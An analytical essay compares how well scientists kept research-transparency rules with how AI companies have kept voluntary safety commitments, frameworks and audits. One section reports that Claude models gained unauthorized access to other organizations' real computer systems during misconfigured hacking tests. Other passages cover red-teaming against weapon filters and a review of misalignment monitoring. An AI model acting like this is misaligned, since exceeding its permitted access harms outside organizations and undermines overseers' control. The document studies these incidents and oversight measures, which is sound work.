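Public trackers depend on the data that sponsors enter. Goldacre and colleagues found that 29.4% of European trials marked as finished gave no completion date, so no one could tell whether their results were overdue. Only 22% of these trials had results, and including them would have lowered the reporting rate from 49.5% to about 41%. A sponsor could therefore improve its score by omitting a completion date. In 2021, nearly half of the trials run by Italy's main non-commercial sponsors had gaps or contradictions of this kind. American law addresses the problem by holding sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their entries.

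A regulation that came into force in 2022 replaced the EU's old guideline, moved trials to a new register and gave national regulators the power to impose penalties. *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a study of the first 234 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 116 on time (49.6%) and 20 late, and 98 had no substantive results. The on-time rate is almost the same as the reporting rate that Goldacre and colleagues had found under the old guideline. Bruckner, who led the study and founded the campaign group TranspariMED, also found 47 supposed results documents that left out the number of participants, data on a primary outcome, or both. No regulator had checked these documents, and none had yet imposed a fine.

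In June 2026 twenty health groups wrote to the EMA about the missing results. In *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (EMA, 2026), the regulators promised email reminders, better monitoring for each country and regularly published figures. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that they have largely kept these promises, and that fewer than 10% of trials with results due lack them, according to the EMA's latest figures.

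A fall from 42% to under 10% within months would be remarkable, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. If all 47 deficient documents belonged to trials in the group of 98, counting any upload would have put the initial missing rate at only 22%. Bruckner notes that regulators still don't appear to check whether the documents contain what the law requires. A dashboard that a Polish team is building shows a different rate from the EMA's, possibly because the public cannot see which sponsors have received extensions.

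Legal duties seem to help in some settings. BMJ Group's *Better adherence is required for greater research transparency, say researchers* (2026) summarizes a study of the safety research that companies conduct after a drug reaches the market. Companies had posted results for 90% of finished studies in the category with the strictest legal duties, compared with 64% of studies outside any formal risk management plan. Other differences between the studies could explain some or all of this gap. Regulators probably also monitor studies more closely when they have ordered them.

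### The ARRIVE checklist

Journals often ask authors to follow reporting guidelines, which list what a paper should say about its methods. Under the ARRIVE guidelines for animal research, papers should state whether researchers assigned animals to groups at random, whether the people measuring results knew which animals had received the treatment, and how the team chose the number of animals. Many journals endorsed the guidelines after they came out in 2010, but reporting barely improved.

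Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested whether a checklist would do better. This is one of the few randomized trials of an integrity rule on working scientists' real papers. It worked as follows:

1. Between March and June 2015, the team randomly divided 1,689 animal studies submitted to *PLOS ONE* into two groups.
2. Authors in one group received an email that told them to complete an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page where their manuscript dealt with each item. The other group received the journal's usual treatment.
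3. If authors did not return the checklist, the journal asked once more and then let the manuscript proceed anyway.
4. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.
5. For the 672 papers that the journal accepted, two trained reviewers independently scored each paper on about 100 questions, without knowing which group it came from.

No paper in either group complied fully with the guidelines. Only one of the 38 items clearly improved. The share of papers that described how the animals were housed and cared for rose from 52.1% to 74.1%.

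Full compliance was a strict standard, and the trial could easily have missed small gains on individual items. The team had planned for enough papers to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a single item, so the trial would probably have missed an improvement of five points. Still, most authors completed the checklist, and their papers remained almost as incomplete as before.

The one item that improved may be the easiest to add at a late stage. An author can look up the cage size and lighting schedule in a few minutes. An author who never assigned the animals at random can only admit it or leave it out, and leaving it out is easy when nobody checks the form. A checklist applied when a manuscript reaches a journal can improve the description of an experiment, but it is too late to change how the experiment was done.

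Hair and colleagues contrast their result with studies of ten *Nature* journals, which made authors complete a different checklist when they first revised their papers. Reporting in those journals improved significantly compared with other journals. The studies were not randomized, so the *Nature* journals may have improved for other reasons, but the timing of the demand probably mattered too. Authors invited to revise a paper for a *Nature* journal are close to a publication they badly want, so they have a strong reason to do what the editor asks. *PLOS ONE* authors could ignore two emails without consequence.

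### Data on request

Sharing data lets others check a result, and it exposed the fabricated mileage data in the paper on signing forms. Many journals now require each paper to state whether and how readers can get the data. Authors often write that the data are available "upon reasonable request".

Gabelica and colleagues tested this promise in 2022 by asking for the data behind 1,792 papers that had offered to share it on request. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* reports that authors declined or did not answer in 1,669 cases (93.1%) and supplied usable data in only 123 (6.9%). They had made the promise voluntarily, in their own published papers.

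Smaller tests have produced similar results.

| Test | Data promised or required | Data supplied |
|---|---|---|
| *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* | 38 authors whose papers indicated that data were available | 6 |
| Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Data Sharing* | 334 trials in three leading journals that declared data sharing | 2 public data sets on a journal's website |
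| *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* | 65 trials before a data sharing policy and 65 after | 2 before and 2 after |

Some authors have good reasons to refuse. Patients may not have agreed to let strangers see their trial records, and several of the surgeons who declined said they lacked ethics approval to share. But an author who knows this when writing the paper should not offer the data. The word "reasonable" also lets authors decide which requests count, and similarly vague honesty oaths had no detectable effect on cheating.

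Reminding authors of the rule does not seem to help much. Savage and Vickers (2009), in *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, asked ten investigators for data that the journals' policies required them to share. Four refused, and still refused when reminded of the requirement. The sample is very small, but these investigators had already published their papers, so the reminder carried no threat.

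Some evidence suggests that authors who withhold data are those whose work most needs checking. *Willingness to Share Research Data* examined 49 psychology papers whose authors had been asked for their data. Twelve of the authors promised to send data later but had not done so six years on. In the papers whose authors shared nothing, 36 of 587 statistical results (6.1%) were wrongly reported, compared with 13 of 561 (2.3%) in the others. Careless record-keeping could explain both the errors and the missing data, so this does not show that anyone was hiding something.

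Rules that journals could check before publication worked better, but only for the parts editors could see. *PLOS ONE* required data statements from March 2014. Federer, Belter and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing in PLOS ONE*, analyzed 47,593 papers from the next two years and found that papers without a statement became much less common, but only about 20% of statements pointed to a public repository, the method the journal preferred. Most referred readers to the paper or its supplementary files, and it was unclear whether these contained enough data to meet the policy.

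### Legal force and control of publication

| Rule | Legal force | What happened after a breach | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| American results deadline | Law with heavy fines | A few warnings and, later, mass reminders | 40.9% on time in 2019 |
| EU results guideline | Penalties left to national governments | Public naming, then letters from regulators | 49.5% in 2018, 83.6% in 2022 |
| EU results regulation | Law with national penalties | Reminders | 49.6% on time among the first 234 trials |
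| ARRIVE checklist at *PLOS ONE* | None | The paper went ahead | No paper met every item |
| Data statement at *PLOS ONE* | None | The journal could hold the paper back | Missing statements became much less common |
| Promise to share data on request | None | Nothing | 6.9% |

Legal force does not explain this pattern. Sponsors met the deadlines in each of the two laws with fines only half the time or less, while compliance with the older European guideline rose above 80% once campaigners and regulators pursued late sponsors. A private journal with no legal power got most of its authors to add a statement to their papers. The comparison of countries with binding and non-binding misconduct policies may have been so inconclusive partly because it classified countries by their written rules and not by how often anyone applied them.

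The model of rule-breaking helps explain why a journal can succeed where a regulator fails. The journal's sanction is small, because an author can usually publish elsewhere. But an editor sees every manuscript and will almost certainly notice a missing statement, and the penalty is immediate. If rejection by one journal is a loss of 10 units to an author and the chance of detection is 90%, the expected penalty (p × S) is 9 units. If a regulator fines one offender in 10,000 and the fine is 1,000 units, the expected penalty is only 0.1 units.

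Of 1,091 trials completed at seven California universities between 2014 and 2017, 64% were registered in advance, which the journals require, and 46% had results posted on the registry, which the law requires for some of them (*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*). The gap within this group of researchers may reflect effort as well as enforcement, because registering a trial takes less work than preparing tables of results. About a third of the trials were not registered in advance even a decade after the editors announced their rule, presumably because many journals are less strict or the researchers never meant to publish in the strict ones.

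A gatekeeper loses its power once the applicant gets through, which is why promises to share data later are so unreliable. It also has no power over people who never apply. A company that wants to hide a disappointing trial can choose not to submit it to a journal, and laws on reporting results exist to deal with this problem.

Funders may be better placed than journals to reach these trials, because researchers need them for their next grant. Bruckner's group reports that a French ministry has cut funding to researchers who fail to register and report their trials. In 2021, the leading French sponsors had posted results for only 3 of their 78 due trials, so reporting could rise a lot if the sanction works.

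## How AI companies have kept their voluntary safety commitments

AI companies do not need approval from a journal or a funder to release a model. They write most of their own safety rules, and outsiders checking whether the companies follow them have to rely mainly on what the companies choose to publish.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, which means having testers look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards. They also promised to share information about risks and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The companies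 also committed to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on each model, research harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was about 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

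A company gets no point if it did nothing or if it did the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. A low score therefore always indicates low disclosure, but only sometimes low compliance.

Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. Some of the eleven may have had good security that they did not describe, since details could help a thief, and some largely don't develop their own models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each publicly met two of the three indicators, so companies did not need to stay completely silent. The average for rewarding people who report flaws was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. Secrecy is a poor explanation for these zeros, because a reward that nobody has heard of won't attract reports. Most of the eight had probably not kept the promise.

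Some of the high scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labeling AI-generated images and sound, but half of them got their points automatically because they made no models that produce either. The eight that did averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child abuse material.

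The scores also depend on judgment. Two members of the team scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions. They would have agreed on about 50% if each had awarded half of the points at random. The team resolved the disagreements by discussion and attributed many of them to vague commitments. For instance, it is unclear what a company must do to "advance privacy".

It is unclear how much of the good behavior the commitments caused. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged under 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps them advertise their products. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, and the White House set up no way to monitor them afterwards.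 Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

### What companies promise in their frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, their policies on dangerous model abilities. Anyone can check whether a company has published one. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), twelve companies kept the promise and six did not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

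A company can publish a weak framework, so Stelling and colleagues at the organization SaferAI graded the twelve documents. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (the company never mentioned it) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and 50% meant decent information with important gaps. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One criterion was whether the company had stated the maximum risk it would accept in each area, such as a number of deaths from a biological attack. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governance (who makes the decisions and who checks them).

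The median framework scored 18%, with Anthropic's the highest at 34% and Cohere's the lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best score on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best practices reached 75%.

The 54% score for combined best practices suggests that companies could do much better by adopting practices that other companies already use. That depends on the practices working together, which nobody has tested. Even 54% is low for an industry that wants public trust. In risk analysis, the combined best practices reached only 39%, so copying each other would not be enough in that area.

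Nearly all the frameworks shared some gaps. No company committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already listed. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Seven of the twelve wrote nothing about internal audit. Most companies qualified major steps such as pausing development with phrases like "as appropriate", and often left unclear who would make the final decision.

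Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had promised, not what they did, and used a deliberately ambitious standard, so these low grades do not show that companies broke their promises. A company with good private practices and a short document would score badly, while one that promised a lot and ignored it would score well. xAI did fall short of its own framework. The framework included a commitment to share evaluation results, but xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report such results. A draft of the framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded them on tests of cyberattack skills. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version in August.

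Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The percentages in the two columns are not comparable, but the companies come in nearly the same order. The companies near the top may care more about safety, or they may have more policy staff, who write longer documents about everything. SaferAI has a possible conflict of interest because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third among the twelve, with 24%.

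A third scorecard covers a wider range of evidence, including companies' answers to a survey. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C and Meta got a D+. Four companies (OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek) had worse grades than in the winter 2025 edition, and only Meta had a better one. The institute also concluded that even the industry's leaders, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were retreating from earlier commitments.

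### Anthropic rewrites its promise

Anthropic's record is the easiest to examine because the company keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy and links to every earlier version. Its lapses and reversals are therefore also easier to find than those of companies that publish less. Stelling and colleagues complain that, without such logs, outsiders often cannot tell a sensible update from a weaker promise.

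The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, worked by if-then rules. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help people create dangerous biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes it as a commitment to pause.

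Anthropic mostly kept these early promises. In an October 2024 review, it reported four shortfalls of its own and judged that all of them posed minimal risk. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could make the model look less dangerous than it was. Anthropic responded to the late tests partly by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, reasoning that rushing makes tests worse.

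The largest success came in May 2025, when Anthropic first activated its third level of safeguards. These included classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content about weapons. Anthropic (2026) says that the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. However, Anthropic also narrowed the third-level security standard in May 2025. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it had to stop, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders.

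In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". But it promises to stay in line with them where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. The main safety goals are now in a separate roadmap, and Anthropic calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments".

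Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Capability tests had also proved ambiguous, so crossing a threshold did not produce the clear evidence that might have persuaded governments to act. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". It could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

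These are serious arguments, and openly dropping a promise is better than quietly ignoring it. But Anthropic could have foreseen the problem of competition in 2023, and it concedes that the situation it describes, having to pause while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". Defenders of the change point out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Critics reply that the policy read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have said from the start that its promise depended on what competitors did.

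In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate, as any company is. Under the earlier versions, it had said in advance when it would have to stop, so outsiders could at least ask whether that point had come.

### Which roadmap goals Anthropic met

Anthropic uses its roadmap page to log progress toward the goals that replaced the old commitments. It keeps the original wording and target dates in a separate archive, *Previous goals* (2026). The table covers the dated goals that Anthropic had completed, changed or retired by October 19, 2026.

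| Goal | First target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how data retention affects the ability to detect misuse | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 |
| Start ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Two projects announced April 2 |
| Inventory and cost estimate for an extremely secure research environment | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype for verifying which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Finished |
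| Checks that training and behavior follow Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Automated red-teaming better than outside participants | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 |

Anthropic also counts its Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals, as fulfilling a goal to publish a roadmap for policymakers.

This is a fairly good record for a set of nonbinding goals. The red-teaming result was the most impressive. Anthropic compared its automated system with submissions from a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find ways past the filters on biological weapons content. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty had taken weeks or months. However, Anthropic designed and judged the comparison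 itself, and it has not yet published the detailed account it promised.

Two goals went less well. Anthropic postponed the work on a secure research environment ten days before it was due, to spend the resources on more basic security improvements. In October it declared the goal broadly achieved, but said it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original plan.

Anthropic dropped the constitution goal 18 days after its deadline. The constitution sets out the principles that Anthropic wants its Claude models to follow. The company kept the public version up to date and tested its models against it. But it had not tested its own safety arguments as extensively as it intended, and it stopped routine checks on a sample of its training data because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. Stopping the checks was sensible if they were redundant, but they may have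 been too weak to find problems, and outsiders can't tell which was the case.

In the roadmap, Anthropic says it will try not to make goals less ambitious just because it cannot achieve them. It gave priorities rather than failure as the reason for these changes. Outsiders can confirm that the company updated its constitution or published a policy proposal, but for most of the other goals they have to rely on Anthropic's own account.

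### METR's reviews

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has required it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models' dangerous abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. The policy requires an outside review of these reports only in certain circumstances. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models did not yet require one, but it arranged reviews anyway. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of the first report. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one that accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

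The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. The METR reviewers thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

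The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing publication of such a critical review, but readers can't know whether another company, or Anthropic in a worse year, would have done the same.

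In November, after getting much deeper access, METR published two further reports on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic counts a threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate and AI is plausibly a major cause.

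The policy defines doubling with an example. If a company uses 3 times as much computing power in a normal year and its methods become 3 times as efficient, the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the research effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress. Anthropic adopted this definition in April 2026, after readers pointed out that the February wording could mean doubling either progress or productivity.

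METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought the August report understated the acceleration, and that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

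Five days later, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated research. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone is not enough to show that it did.

Anthropic wrote in its roadmap that it expected to achieve most of its goals by the time AI could dramatically accelerate research, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027. When it announced that it had met the threshold, it had completed the security projects, the automated red-teaming and the policy roadmap. It was still working on automated investigations of cyberattacks and comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development, both due on January 1, 2027, and it had retired the constitution goal. Because the announcement rested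 on expectations, the company can reasonably say it still has some time.

The public can see METR's conclusions but little of the evidence for them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose when Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. Researchers at both organizations also found much of the evidence ambiguous.

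### Incidents during safety tests

Companies test models before release partly to learn whether they are dangerous, but in 2026 some of the tests caused harm. On September 30, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and about similar patterns across the industry (Painter, 2026).

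Anthropic's own incidents show more clearly what can go wrong before release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had misconfigured the tests and the connection was real. As is normal for this kind of test, the models were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds before release.

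The search for these cases illustrates the role of detection probability. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents on July 30. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff found records that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, dating from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found no other incident as serious.

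Anthropic informed the affected organizations and published its findings, which employers that discover misconduct often don't do. But Anthropic took about eight months to find and disclose the fourth incident, and found it only because an outsider had asked for the records. The company has based much of its public case on the quality of its tests, yet for months nobody noticed that some of them were connected to the internet.

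Companies had also promised to run tests like these, as red-teaming was the first of the 2023 commitments. A scorecard that gives a point for red-teaming counts a dangerous test the same as a safe one. Frameworks that focus on release decisions have the same problem, since the models in these incidents caused damage without being released.

### New laws and pledges

California has started to attach legal consequences to what companies write in their frameworks. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including from models they use only internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

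*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the thinking behind the law. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own risk management, but it requires them to disclose the evidence behind it and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. The European Union has gone further in one respect, by requiring companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to submit frameworks that meet specified criteria. Companies in California have more freedom to decide what to promise.

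That freedom could weaken the law. A company that writes that it "may consider" a pause cannot break that commitment. The fine is also small for the largest developers. Anthropic expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years on outside evaluation alone, a thousand times the maximum fine for one violation. The company has also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If regulators accept that division, Anthropic could break a promise in the voluntary policy without breaking the law.

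OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, led to an early dispute over what counts as a violation. OpenAI treated the model as having high cybersecurity capability under its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework therefore required additional safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI disagreed, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

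OpenAI may well have meant that, but the public could not have known it from the text, and the explanation after the release came from the company that wrote the rule. Stelling and colleagues had predicted this difficulty, since vague commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them. If a court or regulator has to decide such a case, the meaning of the words will matter more than what the company intended.

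In September 2026, companies signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This goes beyond the 2023 commitments, which had no monitoring. The White House has not announced how it would enforce the new pledge, so a company could still sign it and then choose a lenient auditor.

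Anthropic has moved quickly to carry it out. In September it announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators working inside Anthropic could watch models during training, talk to staff and verify that it is keeping its safety commitments. In October Anthropic started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its assessments.

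Anthropic says evaluators must be independent and should not own shares in the company they assess. A joint investment on this scale gives Accenture a reason to avoid upsetting its partner even if it owns no shares. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them. It has promised a proposal on funding, access and independence by December 15, 2026.

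## What the record of science predicts for AI safety frameworks

Five features separate the rules that scientists mostly kept from the ones they mostly ignored:

1. The rule names a specific act. Oaths about reporting income honestly reduced cheating, while oaths about being an honest person had no detectable effect.
2. An outsider can check it. More British universities published integrity statements once Parliament started counting them, but nobody can count how many have a culture of integrity.
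3. Someone other than the promiser investigates. The Karolinska Institute's vice-chancellor was free to overrule the outsider who had found Macchiarini guilty.
4. Something the promiser values depends on compliance. Authors could leave a checklist half-answered because the journal published the paper anyway, but they could not easily skip a data statement that an editor insisted on.
5. The promiser cannot rewrite the rule when it becomes costly. Authors who offered data "upon reasonable request" could decide what was reasonable, and only 6.9% supplied usable data.

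No study has tested these features against each other. The list comes from looking back at about a dozen rules, so few that a different list might fit just as well. A large randomized experiment supports specific wording, but the case for outside investigators rests mostly on a few scandals.

Having something to lose seems to matter most. The American law on trial results has the other four features, yet sponsors missed most of its deadlines while the FDA fined nobody.

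### How the AI promises compare

AI companies now make safety promises in their own frameworks, in an accord with the White House, and in documents required by state laws such as California's SB 53. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor who assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord adds no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

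The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

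| Feature | Company frameworks | White House accord | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific act | Sometimes: some set thresholds, but many major steps apply only "as appropriate" | Sometimes: "hire an auditor" is specific, "controls" is not | Yes for publishing a framework, but the company decides what to promise in it |
| Outsider can check | Mostly just whether the framework exists | Whether a company has an auditor, not how good the audit is | Whether the framework exists, and some of the evidence behind it |
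| Someone else investigates | Only if the company invites them | An auditor the company hires | The state can, but outside audits are optional |
| Valued good at stake | Reputation | Reputation, and goodwill at the White House | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Promiser cannot rewrite it | No | Partly: the companies will set the standards | Partly: a company can rewrite its framework but must have one |

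SB 53 does best, but its fines are small. Suppose that delaying a model by a month would cost a company $200 million, and that skipping a promised test would break its framework in five ways. Even if the state were certain to notice, the fines would total at most $5 million. The law would have to work mainly through embarrassment, or by giving prosecutors something to use after an accident.

### How companies differ from scientists

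Breaches of safety frameworks should be easier to detect than breaches of integrity codes, because the frameworks govern a handful of companies that journalists, watchdogs and governments watch constantly, while the codes govern huge numbers of people whom nobody watches closely. Companies also have more potential witnesses. If two people in a laboratory know about a fabricated result and each has a 2% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is about 4%. If 50 employees know that their company skipped a promised test and each has the same 2% chance, it is about 64%. The true figure is probably lower, because employees share managers and often own stock in the company, so their decisions are not independent.

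Other differences make frameworks weaker than codes. A company has no employer that could dismiss it, and its decisions are worth far more than a journal article. The standards are also less settled, because specialists disagree about how to tell whether a model is too dangerous to release, while every biologist knows what an invented result is. Average compliance matters less with so few companies. Science can survive a small share of fraudulent papers, but if one of six AI companies ignored its safeguards, the danger might be nearly as great as if several did.

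The closest precedent may therefore be another industry that wrote its own safety rules under public pressure. The American chemical industry's trade association started its Responsible Care program in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Coglianese and Nash (2006) report in *Management-Based Strategies* that members had to assess accident risks, write emergency plans, train their staff and inform local communities. The program did not require any particular technology or level of performance. A frontier safety framework similarly requires a company to have a plan but lets it decide how demanding the plan should be.

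*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the pollution records of members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with those of other chemical companies and found that members improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that companies can exploit even a powerful program of this kind, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already identified collective action problems in the program, because each company benefits from the industry's good reputation whether or not it does its share of the work.

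The comparison could be unfair to Responsible Care. Companies were not assigned to the program at random, and it might have improved the whole industry, including nonmembers, which comparing members with nonmembers would miss. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox thought the whole industry was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. The economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants. One possible reason for the difference is that a company bears much of the damage when its own plant explodes, whereas its pollution mostly harms its neighbors. If so, AI companies should be better at preventing failures that hurt themselves, such as the theft of a model, than at preventing harm to other people.

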